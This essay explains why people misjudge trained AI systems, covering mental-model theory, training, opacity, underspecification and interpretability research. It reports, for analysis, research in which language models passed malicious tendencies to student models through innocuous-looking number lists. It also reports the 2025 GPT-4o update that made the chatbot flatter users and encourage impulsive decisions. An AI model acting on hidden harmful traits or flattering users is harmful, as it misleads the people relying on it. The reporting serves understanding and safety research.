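# Why people struggle to form accurate mental models of machine-learning systems

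## Mental models, and what training produces in place of written rules

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, used to explain the system and predict what it will do. Drivers have mental models of their brakes, and people who have used a chatbot even briefly have mental models of the chatbot. People act on these pictures, so errors in them have consequences. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, describes a programmer who works with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software. The programmer believes that the agent cannot read files named in a .gitignore list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. Acting on that belief, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

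People easily make mistakes of this sort about trained systems, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted to fit data rather than on rules a person wrote. Examples include spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots. Researchers disagree about why people form inaccurate mental models of these systems. Some hold that the rule inside such a system is too complex for anyone to state. Others think people can read the rule with the right tools, or that engineers can build systems whose rules people can read. Still others attribute the problem to how people learn about a system, and in particular to the human generalization function, which is how a person's belief that the system will succeed on one question changes after they see its answer to another.

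### From Craik to Norman's calculators

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Philip Johnson-Laird developed this idea into a theory of reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). In his theory, people reason by building a model of each possibility that fits the premises. They accept a conclusion if it holds in every model and reject it if they find one where it fails. People often consider only one possibility, so they miss counterexamples.

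Research on machines adopted a looser version of the idea, and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman supplied much of its vocabulary. His *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) distinguishes the machine, which he calls the target system, from three models. The conceptual model is an accurate, consistent and complete account of the machine, invented by a teacher, designer or engineer. The user's mental model is whatever the user actually has in mind about the machine, which can be wrong. The third is the researcher's model of the user's mental model, which can also be wrong.

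Norman found that users' mental models were incomplete, and he thought people had little ability to "run" them mentally to predict what would happen next. People forgot details, especially of machines they had not used recently, and confused similar devices with one another. They kept up habits that they themselves called superstitions, and they did extra physical work to reduce mental effort.

Norman's best examples come from pocket calculators. He watched experienced users think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on three types of machine. They all cleared the calculator before a new problem, usually pressing the key several times, though only one type needed clearing, and that type needed two presses to empty every register. One woman wrote her partial results on paper because she was afraid that the clear key would also wipe the memory. Norman's explanation is charitable and seems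 right. A person who owns several calculators can either remember which key does what on each of them or press CLEAR too often on all of them, and the extra presses take little effort. A mental model can therefore be worth using even if it is inaccurate. Norman presents all this as observation, some of it informal, and not as measurement.

In a 1988 book, Norman added the designer to the scheme. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains that the designer has one model of the product and the user forms another, but the designer can communicate with the user only through the "system image", the product as the user encounters it. *Conceptual Model*, a teaching slide from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, includes the documentation in the system image along with the interface.

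The scheme assumes that the designer's model is correct, which is safe for a calculator. The engineer who wired the CLEAR key knows which registers it empties, and a line in the manual would have settled every doubt Norman's users had. The designer of a trained system knows how the team trained it and how it scored on tests, but often does not know what rule the system follows. A better interface or a longer manual cannot give users knowledge that the designer lacks.

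### How it works and what it will do

The term "mental model" can mean two different things. A how-it-works model describes the mechanism inside a system. A what-it-will-do model covers only the system's behaviour, including where it succeeds, where it fails and how it responds. A person can have either without the other. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) give the example of the telephone network, which nearly everyone can use, even to dial overseas, but very few people understand. The reverse is common in machine learning, where an engineer can explain the training procedure in full but be unable to predict which photographs a given classifier will get wrong.

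A workshop proposal by Sanchez and colleagues lists many methods for studying people's mental models: interviews and open-text questions, thinking aloud, teach-back (the participant explains the system to the researcher), comprehension scales, free drawing, card sorting and prediction tests, in which the participant forecasts what the system will do. Sanchez and colleagues argue that results are hard to compare because each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is. Interviews capture only what people can put into words. Drawings favour parts and connections, so they suit how-it-works models. Prediction tests measure what-it-will-do models, so someone can get full marks with no idea how the system works.

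*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), the largest recent survey of this work, reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. It suggests that researchers' choice of method depended more on the kind of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models, particularly in work on self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles and on systems that predict or explain. Some studies evaluated how well people understood one system, while others asked about a whole class of systems to elicit lay theories. Some fell outside the distinction between mechanism and behaviour because they framed AI systems through analogies or in human terms.

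When one study reports that users understand a system and another reports that they do not, the results may not conflict, because the studies may have measured different things. Any claim that people's mental models are "inaccurate" needs to specify which kind of mental model was tested and how.

### Does knowing the mechanism help?

Kieras and Bovair tested this question directly in a technical report whose journal version appeared in 1984. They built a simple control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and asked participants to make one of the lights flash. They randomly assigned the 40 participants to two groups of 20.

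One group first learned how the device worked. They read that the panel controlled a "phaser bank" on the starship Enterprise. Power ran from the switch through an energy booster into two accumulators, the selector connected one accumulator to the phasers, and a button fired them. These participants studied a block diagram and had to pass a quiz on it before going on. The rote group did not learn the mechanism. Both groups then received the same training in ten operating procedures, two for normal conditions and eight for malfunctions.

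| Measure | Mechanism group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three memory tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after one week | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after one week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Mean time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The shortcuts are the most telling result. The experimenters deliberately wrote some instructions that took the operator through the whole firing sequence even when a dark indicator light had already shown that it would fail. People who knew what the light stood for could skip the unnecessary steps, and they still did so a week later.

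However, learning the mechanism took 1,141 seconds on average, more than the roughly 760 seconds it saved over the ten procedures that day. Knowing the mechanism also introduced errors. Failing to press a firing button, which meant wrongly concluding that the device could not work, made up 28% of the mechanism group's errors and 5% of the rote group's. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire. The diagram implies that the phasers themselves were broken, so switching to the second accumulator could not help. About 80% of the mechanism group tried it anyway, compared with 90% of the rote group. Most of the mechanism group had the right model but did not use it to diagnose the fault, much as Norman would have expected.

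A second experiment, with only ten participants, looked at why knowing the mechanism helped. This time participants had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those with the diagram needed 7.4 actions on average to find their first working procedure, where the minimum was seven. For four of the five people without it, the first working procedure needed only five actions, but they took 26 on average to find it. By their last run through the malfunctions, the two groups needed almost the same number of actions. The panel had so few settings that people without the diagram could catch up by trial and error.

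Kieras and Bovair conclude that a how-it-works model helps only when a person can infer from it what to do, and that its relevance to the task matters far more than its depth. Kieras reports in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the science-fiction story was unimportant. The useful part was a short, accurate diagram of the device that let an operator work out the next step. It is much less clear whether anyone can draw such a diagram for a trained system, because of how these systems are made.

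### What training does

In *Perceptions of Machine Learning*, Harandi, Crowston and colleagues describe machine-learning systems as "trained rather than programmed". Their own case, Gravity Spy, shows the difference. In this project, volunteers help physicists sort "glitches", bursts of noise in the detectors that search for gravitational waves. A classifier also assigns each glitch to one of 22 known classes or to none of them. Scientists labelled a set of examples, and the developers trained the classifier on them instead of writing down what each class looks like. When the classifier later made mistakes, wrong labels in that set were part of the cause. Fixing the problem meant correcting the labels, improving the algorithm and training again, whereas in an ordinary program somebody would have looked for the faulty line of code.

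Training starts with a network, a chain of arithmetic steps that turns an input, written as numbers, into an output. The steps use adjustable numbers called weights, which are more or less random at first, so the outputs are useless. The developers define a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers in the data. They reduce the loss by gradient descent. A computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process.

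A network with one weight is enough to show a training step. Suppose the output is w times the input, and the data contain one example, in which an input of 2 should give 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2. The loss is the squared error, (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w increases by 1.6 to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. Another step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3.

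The developer chose the data, the form of the network, the loss and the step size, and training produced the 3 without anyone writing it into the program. The same kind of cycle, run on vast amounts of text, produces large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which have billions of weights instead of one. Their developers can print out every weight, but the printout contains no sentence of the form "if the user asks this, do that".

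### A network small enough to check by hand

What the printout does contain is easier to see in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). The network computes two intermediate values and combines them:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

ReLU, a standard part of neural networks, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. With two inputs there are four cases.

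| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, but no single weight contains that rule. The weights on the inputs are all 1, the constant in the second line is −1, and the last line uses 1 and −2. To see the rule, a reader has to work through the numbers together: h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is positive only when both are on, in which case the −2 cancels the count. Changing the −2 to −1 gives a different rule, "at least one input is on", but the −2 produces "exactly one" only in combination with the other weights.

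A second network produces the same table by measuring the difference between the inputs instead of counting. Let h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output = h1 + h2. The two networks agree on all four cases, so someone who had seen every row of the table would have a what-it-will-do model that was right about both for those cases, but could not tell them apart. If both inputs are set to 0.5, halfway between off and on, the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. A how-it-works model is useful in practice because the mechanism determines what a network does on unfamiliar inputs, and its behaviour on familiar inputs is not enough to identify that mechanism.

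Anyone can check all four cases for the small network, but real systems have too many possible inputs to check them all. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image, with each pixel pure black or pure white, can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, which is roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word messages. Testers can therefore only try a sample of inputs, and users see a far smaller one. The weights of large networks are also harder to interpret. In the small network, a reader can name what each intermediate value represents, but according to the superposition hypothesis, large networks store more internal features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons.

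### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow why it produces its outputs. People fail to follow a system for different reasons, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), an article that later discussions of opacity often cite.

Her first is secrecy, where companies and states hide how their systems work to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the result. Disclosing how the systems work, or giving an auditor access, would solve this.

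The next obstacle is a lack of technical literacy. Most people cannot read code, let alone a table of weights, and would learn little from full disclosure. Harandi and colleagues' study of Gravity Spy gives some idea of the problem in practice, though it drew on only six interviews and 425 forum posts. They found that people understood the classifier less clearly the less involved they were in building it. Some volunteers knew that the classifier was supposed to learn from their work but wondered whether it did. In fact, the developers had not yet retrained it on the volunteers' classifications. One volunteer suspected that another forum user was a bot. Better teaching and clearer reporting would have resolved most of these doubts.

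Burrell's remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between how a trained system computes and how people reason. Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a figure is an 8 would mention its two closed loops. The network's intermediate values respond to pixel patterns that lowered the loss, not to loops, bars and diagonals, and training did not require those patterns to be ones people have words for. Neither publishing the weights nor having a degree in computer science removes this difficulty. The developers of Gravity Spy's classifier could inspect all of it, but Harandi and colleagues write that there was no way to understand why it had given a particular glitch a particular label.

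## The view that a learned rule is too complex to state

Many researchers expect better tools to eventually answer questions like the one Gravity Spy's developers couldn't, but others doubt that a short answer exists. They think the rule in the weights has too many interdependent parts for anyone to put into words. If they are right, a person's how-it-works model of a large trained system can only be approximate, no matter how hard the person studies or how much the developer discloses. Statisticians, philosophers, legal scholars and AI researchers have all defended versions of this view.

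### Why developers train a system instead of writing its rules

Programmers write a rule when they know it, as the engineers of Norman's calculators did. Almost everyone can spot a pedestrian in a photograph, but nobody can explain how in enough detail for a computer to follow, so developers turn to training for tasks like this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

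Hinton's remark appears in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They point out that people have the same trouble explaining their own decisions. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often cannot say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we know more than we can tell". Training avoids this difficulty because a developer can collect photographs of pedestrians without explaining how to recognise one. But there is no obvious reason why the trained system's rule should be easier to put into words than the human skill it imitates.

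The statistician Leo Breiman described the same choice in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He wrote that most statisticians assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation, and then use the data to estimate the numbers in it. A small minority, which he put at 2%, treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman had joined the minority during thirteen years as a consultant.

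In the 1970s, one of his projects was to identify which compounds contained chlorine for the US Environmental Protection Agency. A chemist could work out a compound's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into, but the agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and had too few chemists. The project team wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about spectra, using what chemists knew about the traces chlorine leaves. A training procedure then used data to choose which questions to ask and in what order, producing a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. The tree was 95% accurate, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. People wrote the questions for this tree, whereas in a modern neural network, training produces the questions as well.

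Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI progresses through this handover. In the 1970s, statistical methods that used more computation outperformed speech-recognition systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In chess, deep search prevailed in 1997 over attempts to encode a master's understanding, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and build in only methods that can find and capture that complexity.

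Sutton's essay is a short interpretation of history and contains no measurements. It also addresses which methods perform best, which is a separate question from whether anyone can understand those methods. The engineers of Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, for example, wrote its search procedure and could explain it to anyone, yet they could not predict its moves without running it. Still, Sutton gives a reason to think that developers will keep choosing methods that learn the rule from data, because systems with built-in human knowledge tend to fall behind.

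### Many rules fit the same data

Training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, not to find the true rule or the simplest one. A great many settings may lower it equally well, as in the small example of the counting network and the difference network.

Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. A statistician who has 30 variables and wants the best equation using five of them has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. The three equations Breiman gave as an illustration use fourteen different variables between them, and only one variable appears in more than one equation. Each equation "tells a different story about which variables are important", and the data provide no good reason to prefer one of them.

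Breiman saw the same thing in more flexible models. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree that made almost the same number of errors. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and it reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. He describes the neural network experiment in two sentences and gives no further details, so it is little more than an experienced practitioner's anecdote.

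Alexander D'Amour and colleagues supplied firmer evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging about 76% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The team found similar differences in medical systems, including classifiers of eye disease whose accuracy varied on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

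The random seed determined which of the 50 copies coped best with pixelation, so a developer could not have predicted it from their design. This makes it harder to form a mental model of a system from knowledge of its training. A user's mental model of one version also may not fit the next, even if the developer retrains it on the same data. But D'Amour and colleagues could tell their classifiers apart by using harder tests, without reading any weights, and they recommended such tests to other developers.

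The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets out this distinction alongside several others. Textbooks completely explain gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, and D'Amour's team knew every detail of their training procedure. The complexity view is mainly about what a network has learned.

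### What a short summary leaves out

Training could have produced many different rules, and Breiman thought the one it did produce became harder to describe as systems became more accurate. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which are collections of 50 or 100 trees. Growing each tree involves some random choices, so the trees differ, and the forest gives the answer that gets the most votes among them.

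| Task | Errors, forest | Errors, single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He once showed Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One branch singled out a district with long delays, and he later overheard a judge say he had always known the people there were dragging their feet. Understanding why a forest of 100 trees voted as it did requires untangling all of them, so Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He concluded that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods".

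Breiman's own figures support a weaker claim, that complexity can improve accuracy a lot on some tasks. The forest made about a third as many errors as the tree on letters and digits, but the two made almost the same number on diabetes. He also compared forests with only one kind of readable model. A developer still has to find out whether complexity helps that much on a given task.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that what an advanced model has learned is too long to state in a form people can use. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte, so the description must be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far smaller and cheaper. A summary can record the main patterns, but it omits the rare cases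 in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Those cases account for much of the model's size and are often where the danger lies.

A short summary of a learned rule can leave out most of what determines its output. Suppose a trained system scores loan applicants by adding up 1,000 independent cues, all with the same weight and variance. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so each cue contributes 0.1% of the variance in scores. An explanation that lists any ten cues therefore accounts for 1% of the variance, and one that accounts for half has to list 500.

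The ten-cue explanation is also nearly useless for prediction. Its correlation with the score is 0.1, the square root of 1%. If the cues follow bell curves, a person who knows an applicant's ten cues and guesses whether the score is above or below average will be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Everything in the explanation is true, but it could still badly mislead the applicant about the system, because people who read a list of ten reasons naturally assume that those reasons determined the score.

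A computer can print every step of a network's arithmetic. In his talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee grants that such a printout meets a classical definition of an explanation, since each step follows logically from the one before. But he denies that billions or trillions of steps would satisfy anyone who had asked why.

Paul Humphreys gave this limit a general definition in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of being the person is. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose equations scientists write themselves, so a process need not be learned to be essentially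 opaque. Essential opacity is also relative to the observer, so a process that no human could follow might be clear to a being with more memory and time.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. Neural networks are opaque in practice because they have too many weights and connections for even a competent expert to examine them all. The article argues that they are often opaque in principle too, because part of the program formed without human oversight and there may be nobody who knows which parts came from the designers and which from the data. This second argument seems too weak to establish opacity in principle, since people might still be able to work out a rule that nobody watched form. The number of weights and connections is a better reason to doubt that a learned rule can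 be stated.

Complexity can explain only some of people's wrong mental models, because a short rule can also surprise them if it rests on a pattern they would never have considered. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates inscrutable rules from non-intuitive ones. A rule is inscrutable if it is too long and tangled to follow, and non-intuitive if a person can follow it but cannot see why it should hold. The 1,000-cue score is inscrutable even if each cue makes sense. A lender's rule that marks down applicants who use a certain web browser would fit in a sentence, but few applicants would guess it. The pneumonia model that Aaron Bornstein (2018) describes was non-intuitive in the same way, because it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

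### Features that developers discovered after training

In several well-known cases, developers later learned that a system relied on something they had not chosen. These cases differ a good deal in how hard the rule was to state once found, though they are often cited together as proof that learned rules are beyond understanding.

The easiest example to state comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The researchers studied an older type of image classifier, not a deep network, that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. It did well on horses. The researchers traced its score for "horse" back to the pixels that had contributed most. In many photographs, these were in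 the bottom left corner, where the photographer's website had printed a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one.

To check this, they removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. They then grouped the horse photographs by which pixels had mattered to the classification, and found that the classifier also relied on riders and on the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses. High accuracy had hidden the problem because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and had the same tags.

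This is good evidence that developers can be badly wrong about a system they built themselves, but it gives little support to the view that the rule was too complex to state, since "a tag in the corner means a horse" is a short rule. The developers did not know where to look until they used a tool for tracing the score.

An adversarial example is an input with a change too slight for people to notice that makes a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes alter patterns that help to identify objects but that people cannot see. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as glitches. Ilyas and colleagues called the patterns non-robust features, and they are hard to put into words.

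They tested the idea by training a network on pictures that looked mislabelled. They chose a random target class for each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph just enough for an existing network to assign it to the target class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

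If the invisible changes had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than chance, which is 10%. It got 63% right, compared with 95% for a network trained normally. In a stricter version, the researchers shifted every label by a fixed rule instead of picking target classes at random, so all dogs, for instance, got the same wrong label. The features people can see now pointed consistently to a wrong answer, but the new network still got 44% right.

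This experiment comes closest to showing the mismatch that Burrell described. The patterns are real properties of the photographs, they predict the right answer, and no one has ordinary words for them. But the experiment measured how useful the patterns are, not how complicated they are. It also used tiny photographs and networks from 2019. Developers can train a network to depend less on such patterns, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate, so the mismatch is partly a matter of choice.

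### Recent surprises in language models

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had this "teacher" model write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although none of its training data mentioned an animal.

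Teacher models passed on harmful tendencies in the same way. The researchers trained another teacher on insecure computer code, which had the side effect of making it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed ominous numbers such as 666 from its number lists, but a student trained on those lists still gave malicious answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on lists from ordinary models. Anyone who read the training data to predict what the student would learn would have found only harmless numbers.

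The effect did not usually pass between models of different families, which suggests that the numbers have no hidden meaning that any reader could pick up. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, a small enough gradient descent step towards any of the teacher's outputs, even on data unrelated to the trait, will move the student's weights in the teacher's general direction, or at least not away from it.

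Later work narrowed the explanation further. Amir Zur and colleagues suggested in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that certain words and numbers are entangled in a model's output, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of a particular number. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that the effect did not need such entanglement. It depended mostly on a few places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those places out of the training removed most of the effect, and even rewording the teacher's prompts usually suppressed it.

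Within a few months, researchers went from being astonished by the effect to partly explaining it. Nobody can yet detect a preference for owls by reading a list of numbers, but developers can now say when the effect should appear and how to weaken it. This gives them a useful model of what the training process will do, even without a full account of what the weights contain.

OpenAI had a more public surprise in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to its longer account, *Expanding on What We Missed With Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on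 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings may favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's developers had chosen every change themselves and still failed to predict the result, as one would expect if the learned rule were too complex to state. Even afterwards, the company's explanation relied heavily on the word "may". But its account also contains a more ordinary explanation. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The word "flattering" would have given users a fairly good idea of how the model would behave. OpenAI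 could have found that word without understanding billions of weights, by measuring sycophancy and taking its testers' concerns more seriously.

### Is the gap widening?

Some researchers expect neural networks to remain beyond human understanding, whatever tools people build. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in deep learning, said in an October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute that he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside these networks. He thought the reasons were fundamental, although research might turn up interesting clues. His doubt applies to networks as developers now build them, and he hoped for a different kind of AI system, whose steps toward an answer can be broken down into parts people understand.

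Even developers who are more hopeful about interpreting networks concede how little they understand them now. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people outside the field are right to be concerned about this lack of understanding, which he called "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* reprints the passage.

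Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that the gap is growing. Liu Xia (2026), who summarised the editorial for a Chinese newspaper, lists three trends behind their claim. AI systems increasingly help to design and refine other AI systems, in a cycle that takes place in mathematical spaces where human intuition is of little use. They also increasingly communicate with one another, in ways that may drift from human language and reasoning. Finally, they learn about human behaviour faster than people learn about them. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* adds that, according to the editorial, such systems can model people's fear, uncertainty and need to belong.

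Everything so far has assumed that somebody at least chose the data, the loss and the form of the network. That assumption will weaken if the first trend continues. Where an AI system makes those choices, the developer's knowledge of how a system came about starts to resemble a user's. But Horvitz and West are giving a warning in an editorial, not reporting measurements, and they do not claim that understanding is impossible. They write that "without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible", people may come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). The condition would be pointless if such efforts could not succeed. Researchers also disagree about the current evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a claim from October 2026 that most neurons in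 one early language model have a single main meaning, along with doubts that this could ever give a complete picture.

### When a rough summary is good enough

A rule that nobody could state beforehand may still be one that people can state later, so the argument from complexity is rather hasty in concluding that nobody can state it at all. Astronomers recorded the positions of the planets for many centuries before Johannes Kepler worked out that they move in ellipses, a short rule that no one could have written down in advance. Training may sometimes find such rules too. Hinton's remark shows that people had not found a simple rule for recognising pedestrians, but that doesn't establish what a network will find.

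The Rashomon Effect also supports the pessimists less than it first appears to. If many functions fit the data about equally well, some may be simple enough to read, and a developer who wants a readable one can look for it. Breiman himself did not share the pessimists' view, and he advised statisticians to aim for accuracy first and then try to find out why the model works. He thought complex models could give more reliable information than simple ones about how inputs relate to outputs.

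File size is a crude measure of complexity. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can learn in a minute what looking up a name will give them. Part of a language model's terabytes must also store facts rather than rules for using them. And people rarely want to know everything a model does. A paragraph could not cover all of a chatbot's behaviour, but it may be enough to tell someone whether the chatbot can be trusted to add up a column of figures.

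The 1,000-cue example depends on the cues being independent, which they seldom are in practice. Applicants with high incomes tend to have more savings and fewer missed payments, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. When cues vary together, ten of them carry information about the other 990. If every pair of cues has the same correlation r, the share of the score's variance that ten cues can explain is (1 + 999r) / (100 × (1 + 9r)). This formula gives the following results if the cues follow bell curves.

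| Correlation between any two cues | Variance that ten cues explain | Correct guesses, above or below average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 86% |

A modest correlation makes a worthless summary useful. The system's rule has the same 1,000 cues and weights in every row, and only the applicants differ. Whether a short summary helps people predict a system therefore depends partly on the inputs it receives, so nobody can tell just by counting the weights.

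Hendrycks and Hiscott accept much of this. They write that studying a complex system at a higher level is often enough to understand or predict its behaviour. Meteorologists, for example, make useful predictions without following every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do so without explaining a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to attempts to explain networks from the smallest parts upwards. The philosopher Emily Sullivan goes further and denies that complexity itself limits scientific understanding. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports her view that the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. But Sullivan is concerned with what scientists can learn about the world from a model. A doctor might learn something true about skin disease from a classifier and still be unable to predict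 the classifier's next mistake.

These replies don't resolve the worry about rare cases. In the last row of the table, a person who relies on the ten cues is still wrong about one applicant in seven, mostly applicants near the borderline. The summary also works only while the cues keep varying together as they did before. If a new group of applicants has high incomes and no savings, or if people start to manipulate the ten cues the lender has published, the summary can become less accurate even though the system hasn't changed. The horse classifier failed in this way when the researchers separated the tags from the horses. A person can use a rough what-it-will-do model successfully for years on familiar inputs and have no warning that the next input is of a different kind.

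## The view that learned rules can be read, or systems built so that they can

A developer who could read a system's rule could tell how the system would handle an unusual input before one arrived. Some researchers think ordinary trained networks already contain readable parts, and that better methods will reveal them. Others think it is a mistake to try to interpret a finished network when lives or liberty are at stake, and would rather train systems to be readable from the start. Both groups think a system can learn from data without being opaque.

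### Readable parts in an ordinary network

Much of the optimism about ordinary networks goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI. They had spent thousands of hours studying neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron is one of a network's intermediate values, like h1 and h2 in the two-input network. The essay makes three claims, which it labels speculative:

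1. Networks consist of internal features that people can study and understand. A feature may be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several.
2. Weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

The evidence for the first claim is strongest for curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. The researchers generated images that made these neurons respond as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. When they rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded as the response of the neuron for the next angle grew. They then set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the copy behaved much like the original. A wrong account would probably not have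 produced a working copy, but the researchers still did not know what many of the smaller weights were doing.

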